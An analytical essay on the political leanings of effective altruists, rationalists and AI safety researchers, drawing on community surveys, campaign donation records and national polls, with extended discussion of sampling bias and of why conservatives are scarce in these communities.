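The same calculation with the 2024 EA Survey, which had more centrists and more people on the right, gives about 17%. The blog's figure of 16.4% falls between the two. But the centrists may not have split evenly. If they had all chosen 5, thinking it was the middle, the results would be about 9% and 11%, which would leave a good part of the gap unexplained.

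The blog's own data also point to the scale. Of its effective altruists, 16.4% placed themselves on the right half, and more than half of those chose the position closest to the middle. That position drew 9.7% of the effective altruists, the next one drew 3.8%, and the three furthest to the right drew only 2.9% combined. On a separate question about labels, about 5% called themselves conservative, neoreactionary or alt-right, so roughly two-thirds of the people on the right half must have chosen some other label.

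Many of them were probably libertarians, but not all libertarians can have been on the right half. If everyone with a right-wing label was there, that leaves room for only about another 11% of the group, and 15.3% were libertarians. In that case, at least a quarter of the libertarians must have placed themselves on the left. Researchers who see only the left-right scale can't tell a libertarian at 6 from a moderate conservative at 6.

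The different audience also matters, mainly because it includes more libertarians. Their share among the blog's effective altruists was about two and a half times their share in the 2022 EA Survey. Some of that gap may come from centrists who chose "libertarian" because they had no centrist option, but it would take many of them to account for all of it. Effective altruists who read Alexander's blog are also more likely than most to have come to the movement through the rationalist community, where libertarians are common.

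Screwtape had a similar problem when comparing the blog's readers with the American public. The General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, uses a seven-point scale with a midpoint, and there is no sound way to convert answers to it from a ten-point scale without one. Comparisons are safest between groups that answered the same question. On Alexander's scale, effective altruists were about half as likely as readers in general to be on the right. The missing midpoint alone cannot explain that difference, since everyone chose from the same ten options.

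## What is known about the politics of AI safety researchers?

Alignment researchers, who do technical work on making AI systems act as intended, lean left, though less heavily than effective altruists do. In a 2024 survey of about 125 of them, roughly 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative. In newer evidence from federal donation records, employees of AI companies who give directly to candidates favor Democrats, but much of the money from their other donations goes to groups that support both parties. None of these sources measures the politics of people who work on AI policy, the group at the center of the fellowship debate.

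### Two surveys from 2024

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported on a survey of alignment researchers in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Their employer, AE Studio, ran the survey and is a for-profit company that wants more work on neglected approaches to alignment. It also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work.

AE Studio recruited almost all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and promised to donate $40 for each eligible one. Alignment researchers were eligible if they had a current grant for their work, and effective altruists if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Judging by the list of donations, about three-quarters of the alignment researchers (93) and about two-thirds of the effective altruists (164) qualified. The company kept ineligible respondents in its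 analysis and found that stricter rules for inclusion made no statistical difference to its main results.

The $40 may have attracted some people on the edge of the field. AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to alignment research, received 37 of the 93 donations. The camp was short of money at the time, and someone had promoted the survey in its chat channel. One person who responded for that reason later doubted that "alignment researcher" was the right description. But only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp, and about 80% of the sample had funding for their work.

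Respondents came from about two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR. Google DeepMind is not on the list, though respondents did not have to name an employer. Eighteen percent of the alignment researchers led or helped lead an alignment organisation. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30 and 84% were men, while most of the effective altruists were over 30 and 60% were men.

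| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | about 125 | about 250 |
| Progressive to some extent | about 55% | about 80% |
| Conservative | 4 people (3.2%) | 2 people (0.8%) |
| Neither | about 42% | about 19% |

Four of the 125 people in the alignment sample were conservative. If the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 1% to 8% for the conservative share and about 46% to 64% for the progressive share. The true uncertainty is greater because people chose whether to take part. Still, if 8% were conservative and 55% progressive, there would be about seven progressives for each conservative.

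The 25-point gap between the two groups' progressive shares is much too large to be chance. Chance would produce a gap in conservative shares at least as large as the one observed about one time in ten. The groups therefore differ mainly in the last row of the table, where alignment researchers were more than twice as likely as effective altruists to be neither progressive nor conservative. AE Studio describes these respondents as politically diverse. Many wrote in their own labels, which the company says it grouped crudely under "Other".

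### Liberty and compassion

Both groups also answered a questionnaire about moral values, which scores people on three factors. Traditionalism is respect for authority, loyalty and social norms. Compassion covers fairness and care for vulnerable people. Liberty is how much a person values individual freedom, including freedom from excessive government control and the right to personal wealth.

Alignment researchers and effective altruists both scored low on traditionalism, which fits the shortage of conservatives. Both scored high on compassion, but effective altruists scored higher. Liberty scores formed roughly a bell curve in each group, with alignment researchers leaning slightly toward liberty and effective altruists slightly away from it. These are differences between averages, and many individuals in the two groups would have similar scores.

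The liberty factor is close to what Americans call libertarianism, so a higher average is consistent with a field that has more libertarians. But more than 60% of alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so the higher average does not mean that they want the government to leave AI alone. Support was about 55% among those who had published a paper and 75% among the rest, so the overall figure depends partly on who counts as a researcher. Of the personality and moral scores AE Studio used to predict who would support a pause, the liberty score was the most useful, but that ranking doesn't show whether people who valued liberty were for or against one. The company suggested a follow-up on how researchers would react to a government-enforced pause.

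### Why effective altruists are a poor stand-in

Effective altruists are easier to survey than alignment researchers, but on these figures, using their politics to estimate those of alignment researchers would overstate the progressive share by 25 percentage points. It would also understate the share who were neither progressive nor conservative by more than half. The estimate for conservatives would change little, because both samples had almost none.

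The 80% figure may also be a little high for effective altruists themselves. In the 2024 EA Survey, 70% of those who stated a position were left-leaning. The gap is more likely to come from the two surveys reaching different people than from their wording, because someone on the center left might not accept the label "progressive", which would lower the 80% figure. Of the 164 effective altruists who earned a donation, 74 sent it to one of four animal charities and only 17 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk among other things. In the 2017 EA Survey, people on the left were more likely than others to give animal welfare high priority.

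Rethink Priorities also disputed AE Studio's conclusion that effective altruists found AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. It replied that in its own, larger samples, highly engaged members gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. AE Studio pointed out that it had asked how promising each cause was, whereas Rethink Priorities had asked which causes should get more resources. The difference in questions probably explains some of the disagreement, but Rethink Priorities' samples are the better guide to the movement as a whole.

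Concern about AI does not seem to explain the political difference between the two groups. In 2017, effective altruists who gave AI high priority were about as left-leaning as other effective altruists. The people who do technical research are a narrower group than the people who worry about AI, and a survey of everyone who worries about it can hide that difference.

### What donation records add

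Federal campaigns have to report the name and employer of anyone whose donations total at least $200, so outsiders can look for AI safety researchers among the donors. The records omit the names of smaller donors and sometimes list the wrong employer. A person may give a candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Super PACs can accept unlimited sums but can't coordinate their spending with a campaign.

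Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counts 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. The average donor gave over $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI employees gave more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors appeared to work on safety. Anthropic's staff gave the most to Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in San Francisco, both Democrats who had championed state AI laws. Employees of Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, also gave to them. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

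Transformer's *Anthropic*, a tally for the 2026 campaign, includes $5.29 million in gifts from the company's employees to candidates and committees. Of that, $1 million came from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

| Recipients | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Groups meant to support both parties | $3.51 million | 66% |
| Committees supporting Democrats | $890,000 | 17% |
| Seven candidates, all Democrats | $780,000 | 15% |
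| A committee supporting Republicans | $105,000 | 2% |

Six gifts to Public First, which backs candidates who favor AI regulation, make up most of the first row. The rest went to AnthroPAC, a committee Anthropic set up for its staff in April 2026. Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026) puts the committee's receipts at $403,937 by mid-October. A gift to either group reveals little about the donor's party.

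The gifts to candidates look more partisan, but Bores and Wiener were running in heavily Democratic cities, where a donor who wanted AI regulation had little reason to look for a Republican. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties. The donors she spoke to said that party was not their main motive. One of them, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, had given to Democrats and Republicans who seemed willing to take AI risks seriously. These are self-reports, but they are consistent with the large sums the donors gave to bipartisan groups.

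The tally also covers only recipients with a connection to AI. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. The table leaves out this gift, which is more than twice its Republican total. Brown also gave $5,300 to a Republican running for governor of Tennessee, but federal records don't cover state races. Shultz notes that Brown's few earlier donations did not go to Republican candidates, and that the change came as Anthropic was trying to improve its relations with the Trump administration. A large gift to one party may therefore not reflect a donor's long-held politics.

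The donation records cover few people. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, counted 45 Anthropic employees who had given directly to Bores by June 2026 and 34 who had given to Wiener. At OpenAI, 16 had given to Bores and 17 to Wiener. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, called the donors "a subset of workers that have strong political opinions". The records leave out people without strong opinions or without several thousand dollars to spare, and foreign citizens without permanent residence, who can't legally give.

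Gifts from Google's staff, most of whom do not work on AI safety, show a similar lean. Transformer lists $274,451 in gifts from them, of which about 93% went to Democrats and 7% to Republicans. Employees of large technology companies gave mainly to Democrats before AI became a campaign issue. Pardes and Burke's *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right* puts the Republican share at 15% for Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta in the 2022 midterms. The 7% and 15% figures cover different recipients, so the difference between them means little. A Democratic lean among AI company donors could come from the technology industry as much as from AI safety.

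The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* adds together donations from the company's chief executive, board members and investors, so the total is not evidence about its researchers. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $50 million to a pro-Trump super PAC and to Leading the Future, whose network spent $6 million against Bores. Those gifts would have been a misleading guide to the politics of the OpenAI employees who gave to Bores.

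The donation records are therefore weak evidence on party identification, and they can't be used to estimate what percentage of the field identifies with each party. Like the surveys, they show few Republicans. They also show that some researchers care enough about AI regulation to spend a lot of money on it.

### The missing survey of policy staff

The fellowship debate is mostly about people who work on AI policy in government offices, think tanks and advocacy groups. Some of these policy workers will have answered the AE Studio surveys, the EA Survey, the LessWrong census or the ACX survey, but none of these surveys reports their politics separately.

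Alignment researchers may not be a good substitute for policy staff. Among 719 applicants to two rounds of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, AI governance was the research interest most skewed toward women. Most technical alignment researchers are men, and American women are more likely than men to be Democrats, so policy staff could be further left. They could also be further right if organisations that need to persuade Republicans deliberately hire some. The alignment figures can't show which effect is larger.

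AE Studio thought the shortage of conservatives could cause problems like those others have described in universities, especially as both communities did more policy advocacy. The worry is reasonable, but the company's survey did not measure whether the advocates shared the technical researchers' politics.

Donations are even harder to interpret for policy staff than for engineers. Citation Needed, a technology newsletter, lists OpenAI-linked donations to Democrats such as Senator John Hickenlooper and Republicans such as Senator Mike Rounds, and some of the donors are policy executives. People whose job is to get meetings in Congress have a professional reason to give to both parties, whatever their own politics.

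The EA Survey could fill part of the gap because it asks about both politics and careers. The shares pursuing careers in government and policy in 2024 imply between 150 and 270 respondents, enough for a rough estimate of how many were left-leaning. That estimate would still leave out policy staff who are not effective altruists and would include many who work on something other than AI.

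## How well do the samples represent the communities?

Nobody knows the exact makeup of the full communities, so nobody can say exactly how well the samples represent them. We can still work out how unrepresentative the samples would have to be to overturn the results. The finding that most effective altruists lean left would hold even if the samples were very biased, but the exact share of conservatives and most of the small year-to-year changes would not.

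### Why there is no true margin of error

A pollster who wants to know what Americans think can draw addresses or phone numbers at random. Each person then has a known chance of selection, so probability theory can tell the pollster how far the sample is likely to be from the population. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

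About 1,870 people probably answered the politics question in the 2024 EA Survey. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points for the 70% who lean left and about 1 point for the 4.5% who lean right.

The respondents were not a random sample, and the margin-of-error formula does not account for people who never saw the link or ignored it. A critic of the first EA Survey compared it to surveying Oxford's Christians by asking churches to announce a questionnaire. If the Catholic priest is keen and the evangelical pastor declines, Oxford's Christians will appear to be mostly Catholic. Collecting another thousand replies in the same way would shrink the calculated margin of error but would not correct this bias.

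The confidence intervals on the EA Survey's graphs show how noisy a random sample of that size would be. They help to rule out luck as an explanation, but they don't show who is missing. Pollsters have warned about this for years. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) called a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading" (Lee, Link and colleagues, 2010), and Langer (2026) reminded an AAPOR conference of this in *Opt-in Online Research*. Some online pollsters instead publish a "credibility interval", which comes from a statistical model, but AAPOR says the public should not rely on it in the same way as a margin of sampling error.

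Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, a set of notes written for the 2020 EA Survey, says the survey's analysts may be unable to establish that the sample is reasonably representative, and asks, "Without a benchmark, how would we know?" Election pollsters can use the vote count as a benchmark, and national surveys can use the census.

A benchmark would also allow weighting, the standard way to correct an unbalanced sample. Sarah (2024), who works on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the method in a report on a survey of the forum's users. If half of a population are men but only a quarter of the respondents are, counting each man twice and each woman as two-thirds of a person restores the balance. Weighting doesn't help if the men who answered differ from the men who didn't. It also requires knowing the true share of each group in the population, and nobody knows those shares for the political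 views of effective altruists.

It is hard to get a random sample of effective altruists because so few people are involved. When the survey team questioned about 6,000 Americans for another purpose, only around 150 plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and between one and three seemed to have any real involvement. At that rate, the team would have to interview 200,000 to 600,000 Americans to find 100 who were involved.

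In a more modest check in 2014, Hurford and colleagues wrote to 200 randomly chosen members of the main effective altruist Facebook group and offered each a chance to win $250. Only 28 replied. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who had come through the group's ordinary link, but with so few replies this is weak evidence that the two groups were alike. Students made up 35% of the random sample and 53% of the other group, and even a gap that large could have been due to chance. The comparison did not include politics.

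### How many people could have answered?

The Effective Altruism Forum had 13,700 logged-in users in the year to September 2023, and 4,500 in a typical month. About half of its traffic comes from people who aren't logged in, so Sarah estimates that it has 20,000 to 30,000 users in total. The 2,078 respondents to the 2024 EA Survey equal about 15% of the yearly logged-in users, 46% of the monthly ones, or 7–10% of the estimated total.

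None of these is a real response rate, because some forum users are not effective altruists and some effective altruists never use the forum. The user counts are also out of date, because usage fell steadily from early 2023 through 2024, according to the forum's interim head in *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025).

The survey team made a better estimate in 2019 by checking groups whose size it roughly knew. In a poll of staff at several effective altruist organisations, 11 of 28 said they had taken the survey. Respondents included 613 members of the forum, which then had about 1,522 active accounts, and 907 members of local groups, which had about 2,124 regular attendees. All three comparisons give a response rate of around 40%. The team applied that rate to the 926 highly engaged respondents to estimate that there were about 2,300 such people.

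The team had to guess the response rate for moderately engaged people, and considered rates between 10% and 30%. Most of the uncertainty about the size of the movement comes from that guess. The response rate must be far lower among people with little engagement, such as those who have read a few articles.

How well a sample represents a community also depends on who counts as a member. AE Studio's team attributed its disagreements with the EA Survey mainly to different definitions in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The team wanted only people active in a particular cause, whereas the EA Survey included people still choosing a career and people who contributed mainly by donating. Both are reasonable definitions of an effective altruist, but the groups they describe may differ politically.

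### Who is likely to be missing?

Less engaged people answer surveys less often, but this distorts the political results only if their politics differ from those of more engaged people. Suppose 3% of highly engaged effective altruists lean right, and 6% of moderately engaged ones do. With the 2019 numbers of respondents in each group, a survey would find that 4.3% lean right. Even if moderately engaged people had answered at a rate of only 10%, the lowest the team considered, the true figure for the two groups together would be 5.3%, about one point higher.

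The survey also over-represents people who follow the channels that advertise it. In 2022, 29% of respondents came through the forum and 21% through the careers advisers 80,000 Hours. The makeup of respondents can vary a good deal by channel. In 2020, men made up 59% of those who followed a link shared by another respondent and 83% of those who had signed up for an email after an earlier survey. Rethink Priorities considers that range too wide to be a realistic estimate of the error, because neither group could make up nearly the whole movement. The 2020 survey didn't ask about politics, so there is no such comparison for political views.

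The fall in the libertarian share of EA Survey respondents since the earliest surveys may partly reflect changes in recruitment. In 2014, 288 of the 813 effective altruists in the sample came through LessWrong's link, compared with only 27 of 3,567 respondents in 2022. Libertarians are much more common on LessWrong than in the EA Survey.

Conservatives could be missing from the results for two reasons. Some may never have joined the movement or may have left it, and a perfect survey would also show their absence. Others may be members who skip the survey or conceal their views, and only they make the results inaccurate. These members have some reason for caution, since about nine in ten respondents log in or leave an email address. The survey team has heard that some senior figures worry about being recognisable from their answers, although it considers this risk negligible in the data it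 publishes.

Only 34% of respondents to *EA Survey 2024*, about 700 people, live in the United States, which matters for a debate about Washington. In 2022, 2.1% of American respondents leaned right, compared with 2.9% of the whole sample, so foreign respondents do not explain the shortage of conservatives. If between 2% and 4.5% of American respondents leaned right in 2024, that would be 14 to 32 people.

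### What the 2023 LessWrong census shows about advertising

Screwtape's advertising of the 2023 census worked as a small experiment. People announced the census in different places on different days over about a month, and Screwtape tracked the number of responses each day.

Two rationalist podcasts mentioned the census on 11 December, and responses jumped. LessWrong put a banner on its front page on 28 December, which produced a lower but longer rise and about the same number of responses in total. No other announcement had a visible effect. The podcasts' total includes some listeners who would otherwise have answered after seeing the banner.

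When the census asked which other communities people belonged to, respondents often named the podcast *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, and Screwtape thought this was probably because many listeners had come from the podcast. Yet only 16 people said they had found the link there, while 413 named LessWrong. Some listeners may have heard about the census on the podcast and then gone to LessWrong to find it. Similarly, in the 2014 EA Survey, only 45% of those who used LessWrong's link said they had found the survey on LessWrong. Because records of where respondents came from are unreliable, it is hard to correct for advertising afterwards.

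Recruiting through Discord probably had a modest effect on the political results. Discord respondents were a sixth of the sample, so their libertarian share would have had to be 12 points higher or lower than everyone else's to move the overall share by 2 points. Differences of that size are quite possible between online communities and could produce much of a typical change between two censuses, but they could not make a left-leaning community look conservative.

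### How many conservatives could the EA Survey have missed?

In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that election pollsters report a total margin of error, based on the largest error that chance and nonresponse could produce together. The EA Survey can't narrow down the share of effective altruists who lean right without some assumption about the people who didn't answer. If 40% of effective altruists answered and 4.5% of those leaned right, the true share could be anywhere from 1.8%, if none of the other 60% lean right, to 61.8%, if all of them do.

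Nobody believes either extreme. A more useful approach is to ask how much less often right-leaning members would have to answer. Let *m* be the measured right-leaning share, and let *r* be their response rate divided by everyone else's. Then

true share = *m* ÷ (*m* + *r*(1 − *m*)).

If right-leaning effective altruists answered at half the rate of others, each one in the sample would stand for twice as many people, and the true share would be

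0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.5 × 0.955) ≈ 8.6%.

The table applies the same calculation to larger gaps. It assumes that everyone who doesn't lean right answers at the same rate.

| Response rate of right-leaning members, relative to others | True right-leaning share | True left-leaning share |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4.5% | 70% |
| One half | 8.6% | 67% |
| One third | 12% | 64% |
| One quarter | 16% | 62% |
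| One seventh | 25% | 55% |

Most effective altruists would lean left even if a quarter leaned right. For the share to be that high, right-leaning members must have answered the survey at about one-seventh the rate of other members. Based on the 2019 estimate of 6,500 active members, a quarter would be about 1,600 people, of whom only about 84 took the survey.

The available evidence suggests a much smaller gap in response rates. Right-leaning respondents from 2022 answered again in 2024 at about three-fifths the rate of left-leaning ones. If the same ratio applied to the whole movement, the true right-leaning share would be about 7%. People who have answered once may be unusually willing to answer again, so the real gap could be wider. The survey team considered at most a fourfold difference in response rates between highly and moderately engaged members. The same difference here would give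 a share of 16%. A true share of 5–10% seems most plausible, and a share above 16% would require right-leaning members to have a stronger reason not to respond than anyone has yet documented.

Some right-leaning people might answer the survey but choose "center". If half of the centrists in 2024 did this, the right-leaning share of respondents would rise from 4.5% to about 10.5%. If right-leaning people were also half as likely as others to answer, they would make up about 19% of the community, and 63% of members would still lean left.

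### Which results hold up?

No bias that seems likely would be large enough to change the findings that most effective altruists lean left and few are conservative. The same is true of the LessWrong census. In 2024, about ten times as many respondents chose liberal, social democrat, socialist or green as chose a right-wing label other than libertarian. For the two groups to be equal in size, conservatives would have to be about a tenth as likely to respond. Among alignment researchers, progressives outnumbered conservatives by about 17 to one.

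It would take far less response bias to explain the left lean among Astral Codex Ten's readers than the one in the EA Survey. If readers on the right half of the scale answered at half the rate of those on the left, the measured split of 70 to 30 would correspond to a true split of 54 to 46. At slightly less than half the rate, the true split would be even. There is no particular evidence that readers on the right are less likely to respond.

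Differences in response rates could much more easily explain small changes between years. In the EA Survey, a constant right-leaning share of 5.6% would produce both the 2.9% measured in 2022 and the 4.5% measured in 2024 if right-leaning members answered at half the rate of others in 2022 and at 79% of it in 2024. A new mailing list or a different week for the announcement might be enough to shift response rates that much. The movement from left to center left is better supported, because the survey team saw the same people change their answers.

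Exact figures for small groups are the least reliable. Dutwin (2025) reports that opt-in surveys often match national benchmarks overall but become less stable for subgroups. Dutwin runs a competing panel that recruits at random, and so has an interest in this finding, but AE Studio's survey shows the same instability. If ten more conservative alignment researchers had seen the survey link and answered, the conservative share would have risen from about 3% to about 10%.

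## How unusual is the skew, and what explains it?

American effective altruists are much further left than Americans of similar age or education. In the 2022 EA Survey, 77% of American respondents were left-leaning and 2.1% were right-leaning, a ratio of about 37 to 1. Among Americans under 30, liberals only slightly outnumber conservatives. Youth and education explain a small part of the difference, and lack of religion may explain much more. It is still unclear how many conservatives stay away because they dislike the movement's ideas and how many because they feel out of place among its members.

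### Choosing a fair comparison

When a reader suggested that the movement's youth explained the skew, the survey team replied that 31% of Generation Z were Democrats and 17% were Republicans, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. The team admitted that it was comparing ideology with party affiliation, and the two measures can give quite different results for the same people.

Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) draws on more than 13,000 interviews from 2025. Democrats and people who leaned Democratic outnumbered Republicans and people who leaned Republican by 47% to 42%, but conservatives outnumbered liberals by 35% to 28%. Much of this mismatch between party and ideology arises because only 59% of Democrats call themselves liberal, while 77% of Republicans call themselves conservative.

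The EA Survey asks about ideology, so its results should be compared with polls that also ask about ideology. *Young Americans' Partisanship and Ideology*, from PRRI, a polling organisation that studies religion and politics, gives 2025 figures by age and sex. The EA Survey team's reply gives slightly older figures for people with postgraduate degrees.

| Group | Left or liberal | Right or conservative | People on the left for each one on the right |
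|---|---|---|---|
| American effective altruists, 2022 | 77% | 2.1% | 37 |
| All US adults (Gallup) | 28% | 35% | 0.8 |
| Ages 18–29 (PRRI) | 33% | 28% | 1.2 |
| Women aged 18–29 (PRRI) | 40% | 23% | 1.7 |
| Men aged 18–29 (PRRI) | 25% | 33% | 0.8 |
| Ages 30–49 (PRRI) | 30% | 32% | 0.9 |
| Postgraduates | 36% | 27% | 1.3 |

The answer options also differ. National polls offer "moderate", which some people who choose "center left" in the EA Survey would probably choose instead. But the skew would remain even if everyone who chose "center left" did so, because 36.8% of the full 2022 sample chose "left", about 13 times the share on the right and center right combined.

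The 37-to-1 figure is still fragile because it depends on very few right-leaning respondents. If right-leaning people answered the survey at half the rate of left-leaning people, the true ratio would be about 18 to 1. The figure may also be out of date, since the ratio across all countries fell from about 26 to 1 in 2022 to about 16 to 1 in 2024. Adjusting for either problem would still leave American effective altruists far more left-leaning than the general public. For their true ratio to match the one among young adults, right-leaning members would have to have answered at about one-thirtieth the rate of left-leaning ones.

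Rationalists' party split can be compared only roughly with the national one. The 2022 LessWrong census found at least five Democrats for each Republican, though from only about 40 people. Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)*, which counts people who lean towards a party, shows that Democrats led nationally in 2026 by 54% to 38% among adults under 30 and by 61% to 34% among postgraduates. Among men under 30, Republicans led by 49% to 44%, although that sample was small.

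The postgraduate figure also matters for policy fellowships, which recruit experts. A programme that picked at random from Americans with postgraduate degrees would get nearly two Democrats for each Republican, even if it had no connection with effective altruism.

The political split among Astral Codex Ten readers, about 70 to 30, may not be very unusual for educated people. Benton Institute's *A Wider Ideological Gap Between More and Less Educated Adults*, which reports Pew data from 2015, gives a similar ratio of a little over 2 to 1 for Americans with postgraduate experience. On questions about government, social issues and the environment, 54% of them gave mostly or consistently liberal answers and 24% gave mostly or consistently conservative ones. The two measures are too different to compare exactly, but neither ratio is anywhere near that of effective altruists.

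Technology workers probably lean further left than postgraduates in general. Republicans received 15% of political donations from employees of four large technology companies in the 2022 midterms. Donors tend to be more partisan than their colleagues, so this figure probably overstates how far left the workforce leans.

### Age and education

Effective altruists are young, with a median age of 31 in 2024, and young Americans are more liberal than older ones. But most effective altruists are men (66% of respondents in *EA Survey 2022*), and young men are not especially liberal. A group of Americans under 30 with the same proportion of men and typical views for their age and sex would split evenly, with about 30% liberal and 30% conservative.

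Education is a better explanation, and its importance has been growing. *The political realignment of America* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study by Stephen Jessee that measured ideology from answers to 132 policy questions, using surveys of more than 250,000 Americans in the five presidential election years from 2008 to 2024. Over that period, people without degrees became more conservative and graduates became more liberal, though both groups moved somewhat to the right between 2020 and 2024. The gap by education widened within every racial group, most of all among white Americans.

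Even so, age and education together explain little of the skew. In the table, being young multiplies the ratio of liberals to conservatives by about 1.5, and having a postgraduate degree multiplies it by about 1.7. If the two effects multiply, there would be about two liberals for each conservative among young postgraduates. The real ratio could be higher if young postgraduates differ from older ones, but it would have to be many times higher to reach 37.

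Attending a famous university might push people further left than attending an ordinary one. About 12% of respondents in 2022 had gone to one of the world's top ten universities, and 38% to one of the top hundred. Both shares are high for any community, but most respondents had gone somewhere less prestigious. The share who attended a top university may be higher among Americans.

The influence could also run the other way, from politics to age and education. If something about effective altruism appeals to liberals, it will attract young people and graduates partly because they are more likely to be liberal.

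### Religion

About 80% of respondents in 2022 were atheist, agnostic or otherwise non-religious, and secular Americans are much more liberal than average. According to Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off*, 67% of atheists and 57% of agnostics called themselves liberal in 2023–24, compared with 24% of all adults.

Atheists are a closer match for effective altruists than graduates or young people are. Pew Research Center's *8 Facts About Atheists* (2024) reports that 64% of American atheists are men and 77% are white, almost the same proportions as in the EA Survey. Seven in ten are under 50 and 48% have a college degree, so they are older and less educated than effective altruists but younger and more educated than the public.

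A rough calculation gives an idea of how much religion could explain. Suppose 80% of American effective altruists were as liberal as atheists in general, and the rest were as liberal as the average American. The liberal share would be

0.8 × 67% + 0.2 × 24% ≈ 58%.

Using the figure for agnostics instead gives about 50%. On these assumptions, religion would account for between half and two-thirds of the gap between the public's 24% and the survey's 77%.

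That probably somewhat overstates how much of the skew religion accounts for. The 80% covers respondents in every country, and Americans may be more religious than the others. Some of the non-religious respondents are neither atheists nor agnostics, and Americans who describe their religion as "nothing in particular" are much more likely to be moderates than atheists or agnostics are. The calculation also doesn't establish cause, since some people leave a church because they dislike its politics.

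Religion can help explain the shortage of Republicans too. Pew found that 82% of atheists were Democrats or leaned that way, which means at least 4.5 Democrats for each Republican. A mostly secular community would have few Republicans even if it treated everyone the same.

### Who has heard of effective altruism?

People can't join a movement they haven't heard of, and in 2022 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to have heard of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities surveyed 6,130 Americans that April for *How many people have heard of effective altruism* and weighted the results to represent the country. Respondents picked the terms they knew from a long list, and those who picked "effective altruism" then had to explain it in their own words.

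The explanations mattered because many people can guess the meaning from the two words. Under the stringent standard, an explanation had to be specific enough that the person had very likely encountered the movement. Under the permissive standard, vaguer answers also counted if they were broadly right.

| | Permissive | Stringent |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Independents | 7.7% | 2.9% |
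| Republicans | 4.3% | 1.5% |

These percentages are probably too high. About 10% of the people who met the stringent standard also claimed to know "gastronomic realism", an extremely obscure term, compared with about 3% of the whole sample. Rethink Priorities suspected that some respondents had looked up "effective altruism" before explaining it.

The party gap in awareness matters more here than the absolute numbers. If people joined in proportion to how many had heard of the movement, roughly two Democrats would join for each Republican. Education would explain some of that gap, because people with more education were more likely both to know the term and to be Democrats.

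Who joins also depends heavily on what happens after people hear of the movement. The median age of Americans who knew of it was 37, but the median age of American members was 27. By the stringent standard, the difference in awareness between men and women would have made the movement about 60% male, but it was about 70% male at the time. If awareness falls so far short of explaining members' age and sex, it is unlikely to explain most of their politics.

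The party gap in awareness may also have shrunk. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) found only a slight tendency for Republicans to be less aware of the movement. A second wave of the same poll, which Rethink Priorities ran between February and April 2025, found a slightly smaller gap. But only 73 of the 4,890 people in the 2024 poll seemed to know of the movement, which is too few, once split by party, to tell whether the gap really changed.

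### What Republicans think of the idea

In both waves of the poll, people who had not heard of effective altruism also reacted to a short description of it. The text described effective altruists as using reasoning and evidence to find the best ways of doing good, and it mentioned global poverty, factory farming and risks from AI. In 2024, 73% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans responded positively. In 2025, 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans responded positively, while 4% and 10% responded negatively.

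Half of Republicans liked the idea and very few disliked it. The difference between the parties is much smaller here than among members. The ideas themselves could still be what keeps Republicans away, because joining takes far more enthusiasm than giving a favorable answer in a poll, and a modest difference in average opinion can become a large one among the most enthusiastic people.

Suppose enthusiasm for the movement follows a bell curve with the same spread in each party. The positive ratings from 2025 then imply that the average Democrat is 0.44 standard deviations more favorable than the average Republican, and the negative ratings imply almost the same gap. If one in a thousand Republicans who have heard of the movement is keen enough to become active, then four in a thousand Democrats who have heard of it would be. One in a thousand is a reasonable order of magnitude because the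 movement has perhaps 2,000 active American members and two or three million Americans have heard of it.

If Democrats were also twice as likely to hear of the movement, as they were in 2022, there would be about eight Democrats for each Republican. The exact ratio means little, because enthusiasm may not follow a bell curve at the extremes. But ordinary differences in taste and exposure could produce a very lopsided movement even if nobody discriminated against conservatives.

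Both waves came before the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism in 2026. Republican opinion started lower than any other group's and fell between the two waves, and it may have fallen further since.

### Do the causes put conservatives off?

Some effective altruists think their movement attracts few conservatives because it asks people to care about strangers as much as about their own community. On this view, a conservative would rather support a local church or charity than buy bednets for people on another continent.

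Some American conservatives support helping foreigners. World Vision, a Christian charity popular with evangelicals, invites donors to buy chickens for poor families abroad. One effective altruist suggested that a charity that sewed Bible verses into its bednets might raise money from people the movement doesn't reach now. A 2026 Rockefeller Foundation poll found that seven in ten Americans supported spending 2% of the federal budget on foreign aid, double the share spent before the 2025 cuts, and that this support crossed party lines. The foundation supports aid, so it has an interest in the result. It is also much easier to approve of government aid than to give away a tenth of one's income.

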